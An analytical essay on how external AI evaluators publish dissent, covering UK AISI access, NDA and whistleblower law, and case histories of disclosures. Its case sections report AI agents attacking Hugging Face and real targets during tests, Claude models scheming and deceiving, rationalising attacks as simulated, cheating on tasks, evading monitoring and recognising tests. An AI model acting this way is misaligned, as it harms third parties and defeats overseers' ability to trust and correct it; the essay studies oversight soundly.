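
The UK AI Security Institute is funded by the government, but developers choose whether to submit models for testing before release, so its access is not guaranteed. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a *Financial Times* story relayed in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

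Anthropic said in a short public statement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It did not really give a reason for the restriction.

A fuller reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report, while Anthropic declined to comment. Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was by then the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted,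 according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model because of unflattering results the institute had published less than a month earlier, on 4 August. The results, which 吕 (2026) covered for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, showed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 incidents.

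But the White House request is a better explanation. It also applied to OpenAI, and it came after the US temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's earlier models in June. The main difficulty is that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the time that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The US may have finished reviewing Astra sooner or treated the two models differently. Neither possibility is evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute.

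The institute was at least hard to drop quietly. People expected it to test Anthropic's models, so its absence was news within days, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would get to review the most advanced AI. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access, and the *Telegraph* reported that he had lobbied for this. A small non-profit working under a codename would have neither this public attention nor a government to argue for it.

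Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he also said the UK had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). In the model, such insecurity should make an evaluator more willing to publish, because access that may end anyway is worth less. If access has a one-in-five chance each year of ending for political reasons, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the threshold for publishing falls from 1.8A to about 0.51A. Real evaluators might well become more cautious instead, to avoid giving a developer or government another reason to shut them out.

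## When the law protects or requires disclosure

An evaluator that accepts the loss of its access can still face a lawsuit for breaking its NDA. Its protection depends mostly on whom it tells. American law protects people fairly well when they report suspected lawbreaking to an official in confidence, or file the evidence in court under seal, which keeps it from public view. It gives almost no protection to people who go public. None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires an outside evaluator to report its findings to anyone, whereas financial auditors have some legal duties to report.

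Suppose the developer releases the model that the biosecurity group tested. In the system card, the developer states that no novice in its own trial completed the laboratory step, and gives this as a reason for the release. But the group has read the trial records under its NDA, and they show that two novices succeeded.

### Telling an official in confidence

The most useful US protection for external evaluators is a 2016 amendment to federal trade-secret law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). It lets an individual disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official without liability under any trade-secret law, provided the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

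The immunity has gaps for an evaluator. It protects individuals, so the employee who makes the report is safer than the organisation. It doesn't cover reports to foreign bodies such as the UK institute or the EU's AI Office. More importantly, it blocks only trade-secret claims, so a developer could still sue for breach of an NDA. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone reporting a crime, but the organisation might have to go to court to find out whether its report qualified.

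The group also needs a law that the developer may have broken, since an inaccurate system card isn't automatically illegal. One such law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so a claim about novices could fall under the ban if the laboratory step matters enough. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

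An employee of the group could therefore take the trial records to California's attorney general and rely on the federal immunity. If the company had merely miscounted, it might not have broken any law, but the immunity requires only a suspected violation. A bigger problem is that the ban doesn't cover models trained with 10²⁶ or fewer computing operations, however capable they are, because SB 53 doesn't define them as frontier models.

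SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the company's biosecurity team could show the records to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company could not lawfully use a contract to prevent it. An outside tester with the same records has no such right. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

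New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but has no whistleblower section. Workers there depend on the state's general labour law, which also covers individuals who work as independent contractors. That law might protect a consultant whom a developer hired directly, but probably not an employee of an organisation such as METR.

Both states let developers redact the safety documents they publish. Under SB 53, a developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The largest developers must also publish how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to publish the evaluators' conclusions. Readers could learn that the biosecurity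 group was involved without learning that it disagreed.

### Whether Anthropic's stock market listing matters

Since 2011, Rule 21F-17 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has forbidden anyone to impede an individual from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The individual doesn't have to be an employee. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from going to the SEC.

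The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over its agreements with departing employees. The rule therefore applied to Anthropic before its shares began trading in November 2026.

The listing still matters because Anthropic now tells investors much more, and a false safety claim can violate securities law if it misleads them about something material. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a warning from the company's prospectus that errors, misalignment or security exploits "may result in real-world consequences". If a listed developer told investors that its tests had found no dangerous skill when its records showed one, the group's employee would have a much stronger case to take to the SEC than the system card alone would provide.

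If the developer is publicly listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects people who report fraud against its shareholders. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that this protection extends to employees of a listed company's private contractors. The Act could bar an evaluator from firing an employee who reported such fraud by the developer, but it wouldn't require the developer to keep working with the evaluator.

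### Putting the evidence before a court

The federal immunity also covers trade secrets in a complaint or other court document if the person files it under seal. But the group would need grounds to sue, and disagreeing with a system card isn't enough. It might have grounds if the developer had repeated the false claim to win a federal contract. The False Claims Act lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over such fraud and requires them to file their complaint under seal.

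An evaluator is perhaps more likely to end up in court because someone else sues the developer. Duball describes a class action in California against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated that attack, so the plaintiffs could want to know what the two organizations saw. An NDA generally doesn't excuse a witness from a subpoena, though the developer can ask the judge to keep the evidence confidential. The judge might then learn about a disagreement without the public hearing of it.

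### Going to the public

No general American statute protects an evaluator who breaks an NDA to warn the public. The First Amendment offers limited help, because the evaluator agreed to stay silent. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar a damages claim against newspapers that had broken a promise of confidentiality.

Criminal charges seem unlikely if the evaluator only wanted to warn people, because the federal crime of trade-secret theft requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. The developer's realistic options are to sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication. Employees of the American government's own evaluator face a stricter rule, because a separate statute makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

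The EU has gone further in protecting publication. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though the European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign this chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), promise independent external evaluators free access to models already on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing models or publishing findings.

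Evaluators must meet five conditions, including not using their findings to make threats and following the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's published contract excerpts have no comparable deadline.

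These promises appear in the Code's measure on monitoring models after release, so they would not clearly protect the biosecurity group, which tested its model before release. An appendix to the Code covers earlier testing. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must use independent external evaluators unless they can't appoint a qualified one or the model is similarly safe to one that already complies. The developer then includes any available external reports in its own report to the AI Office. It must let evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings", but also respect existing confidentiality obligations. If the group's NDA gave the developer an approval right, the Code would probably leave that right in place.

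The AI Office gets the developer's report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It doesn't settle whether a direct fee, such as the one Anthropic pays Accenture, counts as dependence.

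A separate EU law, the Whistleblower Directive, offers the strongest protection for public dissent, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect people who go public after regulators fail to act by the deadline, usually three months, or who reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. It also covers people who work for a company's contractors, and can protect them from liability for breaking confidentiality. It might help a tester in Paris, but a tester in California who signed an NDA under American law couldn't count on an American court to apply it.

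### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

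The administration and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce their plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

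Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines include a duty to publish the auditor's findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, which could keep an objection private. The auditor's task is also narrower than judging whether a model is safe to release, so the auditor could truthfully report that every control works while thinking the company has drawn the wrong conclusion from its tests.

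The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Whether an auditor can disagree in public will therefore depend on its contract with the company. Any company that hires a new auditor to meet the deadline has less than a month to negotiate those terms.

### Why safe harbours don't reach evaluators with private access

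People who test public AI products without permission can break the terms of service by trying to bypass safeguards, and the company can sue them or suspend their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving those who are suspended a fair appeal.

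Longpre and another group of colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. The EU Code's promise not to retaliate against evaluators is close to what they wanted.

These proposals protect what researchers find by testing a publicly available product themselves. The biosecurity group learned about the two novices from private records, which the developer shared because the group had agreed to keep them secret. A promise not to sue people who test the public model wouldn't cancel that agreement.

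A safe harbour could still help if the group tested the released model from scratch, as any outsider might. But the developer could argue that the group knew what to look for only because of the confidential records.

### What the biosecurity group could say

The table assumes that the group is American and that its NDA gives the developer an approval right.

| Audience | What the group could say | Protection | Legal risk |
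|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, in confidence | "The system card misreports the trial, and these are the records." | Federal immunity from trade-secret claims for the individual who reports | Low to moderate: the developer could still sue for breach of contract |
| The SEC, in confidence | "The company told investors something that these records contradict." | Rule 21F-17 stops the developer from using the NDA to impede the individual | Low, if the report concerns a possible securities violation |
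| A court, under seal | The full records, attached to a complaint | Federal immunity for the individual who files | Moderate: the group needs a valid claim and must pay for the case |
| The public | "The system card gives too little evidence for its conclusion." | The statement relies only on public information | Low, unless the contract also restricts criticism |
| The public | "We tested the released model, and two novices succeeded." | A safe harbour, if the developer offers one | Moderate: the developer could say the test used confidential knowledge |
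| The public | "We have seen evidence that the claim is false." | Very little | High: the statement reveals what the group learned under the NDA |
| The public | The trial records | Very little | Highest: breach of contract, a trade-secret claim and a possible court order |

The group would be wise to talk to a lawyer first, which the federal immunity allows. An employee could then report the records to the attorney general while the group published a criticism based only on the system card. That criticism would be much weaker than one based on everything the group knows, because the developer could reply that its trial found no successes, and the group couldn't cite the records that contradict that claim. The attorney general could investigate but wouldn't have to act on the report or tell the public about it, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

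## Concerns made public since 2023, and how late or how fully

Evaluators have published a fair number of concerns since 2023 despite the disincentives, but hardly any were dissent in the strict sense. Most were warnings that a test had been too short or too shallow, or criticism of a problem the developer said it had already fixed.

### GPT-4 and FrontierMath

ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. OpenAI published this result in the system card when it launched the model in March 2023, and openly disclosed that ARC's access had been limited. It added that the launched version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, in a passage that METR later reproduced in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*. Weakness in these areas had partly held the earlier versions back, so a careful reader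 could infer that the reassuring result was already out of date when it appeared.

OpenAI described the missing experiments as a next step and launched GPT-4 without them. METR, the evaluator, did not correct how people read its work until 2024, more than a year after the launch, when it stated that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. Few people noticed until January 2025, when an online post complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote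 the problems hadn't known about the funding either.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also disclosed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch was holding back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

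OpenAI's funding of the test stayed secret for only about six weeks after the announcement, but it was disclosed when OpenAI had a score to publicise. Outsiders couldn't ask about the funding until that score was in the news. Readers then waited four months for a score that didn't come from OpenAI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The model and the test conditions had both changed since December, so the gap between this score and OpenAI's isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

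### Warnings published on launch day

METR published its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI launched them. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A better scaffold can raise a model's score, and METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

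This caveat weakens any safety claim based on the result, because METR hadn't found the limit of what o3 could do. METR said that testing before launch was not enough by itself to manage risk, a criticism of the whole approach that would have applied even if METR had been given months. It didn't say that o3 was dangerous or that OpenAI was wrong.

OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Four months later, for GPT-5, it also answered METR's assurance checklist, and its answers gave METR some information that no short test could provide.

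On 22 May 2025, a month after o3's release, Anthropic itself published Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4 in the system card for the finished model. Apollo had tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, either publicly or internally. This is probably the bluntest pre-launch advice from an outside evaluator that has been made public.

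Anthropic replied that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said the main cause was training data it had accidentally left out, and that it had since largely fixed the problem. Apollo thought the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice, which it could have left out. But it released the warning together with its own response, and the system card didn't include a new verdict from Apollo on the finished model. Apollo also wasn't contradicting Anthropic, which had never claimed that the early version was fit for release. The case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will publish harsh criticism it thinks it has dealt with, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if an evaluator objected to the version it was about to sell.

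### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Because outsiders would be able to retrain the model, OpenAI's researchers first tried to make it dangerous themselves by training it on biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), they reported that the retrained versions scored below o3 on internal tests, and that o3 was itself below "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the document it published with the model, OpenAI also concluded that the ordinary version did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for High in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement.

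METR had reviewed the methods for these experiments before the release. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and did not ask them whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17.

METR (2025) published its own summary on 23 October, about eleven weeks after the release. By METR's count, OpenAI had:

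- followed five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's full abilities;
- followed two of the six on additional tests;
- met one of the three requests for information;
- not adopted the one safeguard METR suggested, which METR had given low priority.

The ninth is probably METR's urgent request that OpenAI provide clear criteria for calling a model High. METR considered the request only partly addressed.

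OpenAI's argument depends on those criteria. The company reasoned that retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and that o3 was below High. Outsiders can examine the comparison between the two models, but they can't check the claim about o3 without knowing where High begins. There was reason to ask where that is, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions.

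OpenAI told METR that it decides such matters through "a holistic process" that covers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR said publicly that it still had concerns about how OpenAI turned its idea of High into something measurable. This is the closest METR's published comments on OpenAI's models come to saying that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, although METR never said that gpt-oss was above the threshold.

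At OpenAI's request, METR also removed a passage from its discussion of how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria. The passage mentioned differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR says that its conclusions didn't change. The cut was small, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI hadn't fully met.

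The eleven-week delay also left the public with only OpenAI's account of the recommendations, which the company had given at the release. By the time METR published its own, people had been downloading the weights since August, and OpenAI had no way to take them back.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Forlini (2026) reports the sequence of disclosures in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and a team from METR and Redwood Research published its own 91-page report.

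The outside report therefore appeared about six weeks after the attack, which is quick for an investigation of this size. But OpenAI had set the dates the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides had agreed on seven questions. The day before they reached that agreement, METR had published a list of what such investigations ought to answer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, name three topics from that list that their investigation didn't cover:

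- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problem, so some of the most embarrassing facts about the company came from OpenAI itself. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that OpenAI admitted to missing early signals. The outside team had no mandate to say whether that account was complete. It also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document should be read as confirming the other.

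METR had asked for deeper access than the team got. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce what it did. The team couldn't run the internal model that led the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

The team had much more success getting data, apparently because it kept reporting what was missing. It started with about 80 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen, and soon received about 200 more. On 3 August it asked for a broader set, but said it could go ahead without one if it described the gap in its report. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take too long. In its next draft, the team warned that it might have missed important events, since its records seemed to cover only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked,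 found that they covered roughly 30%, and invited the team back to work with a much larger set. The final 1,300 records contained more than 90% of the agents' messages to one another.

By then the team had substantially rewritten its report twice, so some of the 25 days between the first draft and publication went on improving the evidence. OpenAI also used that time for several rounds of comments and redactions. If OpenAI had held the team to the two days originally planned, the public would probably have got the report sooner, but it would have been much weaker.

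Wijk and colleagues could describe these redactions in some detail. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. The team also calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity from its records, but believed the true figure was 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for preferring the lower figure as intellectual property, so readers can't check it. This figure matters little, but a similar redaction could seriously undermine a more important one.

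The investigators also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring and done more to keep models off the internet during testing. METR has addressed some of what the August agreement left out. In September, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

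### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute more quickly disclosed its own incident, in which agents under test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July 2026. The institute published its *Incident Report* one week later, on 4 August, and a deeper analysis on 23 October.

In August the institute was open about its mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The institute said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, though the institute helps to fund METR.

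When the August report came out, the institute couldn't yet tell why the model had behaved as it did, including when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it had believed that everything was part of the test. The model may therefore have been less to blame than it appeared, and the institute more. Anthropic first said that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This was fair, but it drew attention to the test more than to the model.

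Anthropic had just said something similar about three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. On 30 July it called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

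Outside scrutiny seems to have made Anthropic's disclosure more complete. While gathering records to share with METR in August, the company found some that its first search had missed, including records of a fourth incident. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

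The institute's October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), made the charitable reading of the model's behaviour harder to defend. The researchers reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models.

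Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they detect that they are being evaluated. An improvement that depends on a model detecting the test could disappear in ordinary use. Of all these cases, this is the best example of how public disagreement ought to work, because a government evaluator and a developer published competing interpretations of the same behaviour at the same time, so readers could compare them.

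### A count of METR's partnership reports

These are the cases that attracted attention, so they may misrepresent what evaluators usually conclude. METR's own list of its model evaluations is less selective. From March 2023 to September 2026, it contains 12 reports that METR made in partnership with developers and three made with no company involvement.

The table classifies seven of the 12 reports, leaving out those on GPT-4o, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with o1, Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. "Agreed" means METR also judged the risks it examined to be low or the model to be below the relevant threshold. "Too thin" means METR mainly warned that its evidence couldn't settle the matter.

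| Report | METR's position | Main reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | Too thin | METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Too thin | METR could not confidently say how capable the model might be at most |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Agreed | The model showed no worrying ability to act autonomously |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Too thin | METR had little time and used simple scaffolds |
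| GPT-5, August 2025 | Agreed | The judgement relied partly on OpenAI's assurances |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Agreed | METR had not verified OpenAI's assurances |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Agreed | METR had no robust measurement of the model's abilities |

METR agreed with the developer's overall conclusion in four of the seven reports, found the evidence for it insufficient in three, and disputed it in none. Some of these classifications are debatable. METR also found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, which is mildly reassuring. The entry for GPT-4.5 is based on a summary by Longterm Wiki.

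The report on GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest to classify, because the model cheated so often that METR's usual measurement became unreliable. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still agreed that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. If METR had relied only on its own measurements, the report would belong with the three that found the evidence too thin.

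All the classified reports from GPT-5 onwards are agreements, and they rely more heavily on information from the developer. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment, METR assumed that OpenAI's statements were true, including the statement that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR may have become more willing to agree because it was better informed, which would be a good reason, but these agreements are only as reliable as the information OpenAI gave it.

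The absence of disputes does not establish that developers are suppressing them or that the models were safe. The models may have been below the thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold is very high, and an evaluator with complete freedom might well have agreed with the developer every time. However, a report that a developer blocked would not be on the list, and outsiders do not know how many evaluations METR started and never published.

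Seven reports are also too few to help much. Suppose METR privately disagreed with developers one time in ten and was free to publish every disagreement. The chance of seeing no disputes in seven reports would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If developers blocked every dispute, the chance would be 100%. Seven reports without a dispute are therefore only about twice as likely under total suppression as under total freedom. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now put suppression at about 68%. If METR disagreed less often, the shift would be even smaller.

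METR produced three reports without any company's involvement, so no developer could have blocked them. They are of limited use as a comparison because they covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that were behind the best American ones at the time, which gave METR less reason to raise an alarm.

Evaluators can also sincerely agree with a company and be too optimistic. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments as a reassuring sign that the company would catch catastrophic misalignment. Within three weeks, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. METR's praise wasn't exactly wrong, because it concerned models that OpenAI's staff were using, while the attack came from models under test. It was an honest judgement based on what OpenAI had shown METR, but in the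 count it looks the same as an agreement that was correct, or one that METR reached because it had no right to publish anything else.

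## METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

METR has been blunter in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports than in its reports on OpenAI's models. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to November 2026. METR usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised the reasoning. In May 2026 it also said that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, which is public dissent in the strict sense. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but let METR publish it.

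METR grades the issues it raises as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue adds meaningful doubt about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR disagrees with the conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in its October 2025 review or in the updated versions of its March and May 2026 reviews.

### A corrected answer about training

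In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic said that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

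METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mainly objected that Opus 4 might be hiding some of its reasoning. The model might be too weak to conceal a long plan, but keeping quiet about a bad motive is much simpler. If training had discouraged it from writing down suspicious thoughts, it might have learned to act on them without writing them down, and people reading its chain of thought would notice nothing. It might also recognise tests without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests weaker evidence. METR considered significant hidden misalignment unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

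How seriously to take this worry depended on how Anthropic had trained the model. In its answers to METR's assurance checklist, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, but it published an account of the correction.

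This is good evidence that private access can make a public document more accurate. An evaluator that had accepted Anthropic's first answer would have based its agreement partly on a mistake.

METR had few other ways to check what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether they would describe the same facts. By publication it had done only one such interview, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

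Before the public saw either document, Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR had found. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Readers of the published review therefore can't tell how weak METR found Anthropic's original argument.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR dealt with this problem in March 2026 by publishing its reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report. Anthropic now argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR thought the five redactions in the public version were mostly reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

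METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* set out two major objections. One was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. METR expected models to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected the models' behaviour.

While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had itself found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5. The comparison was rough because METR had used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating. Its preliminary tests also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when it answered without a chain of thought. METR had not yet run these tests on Opus 4.6 but expected it to do at least as well.

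METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all use.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had not convincingly shown what Opus 4.6 was unable to do. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

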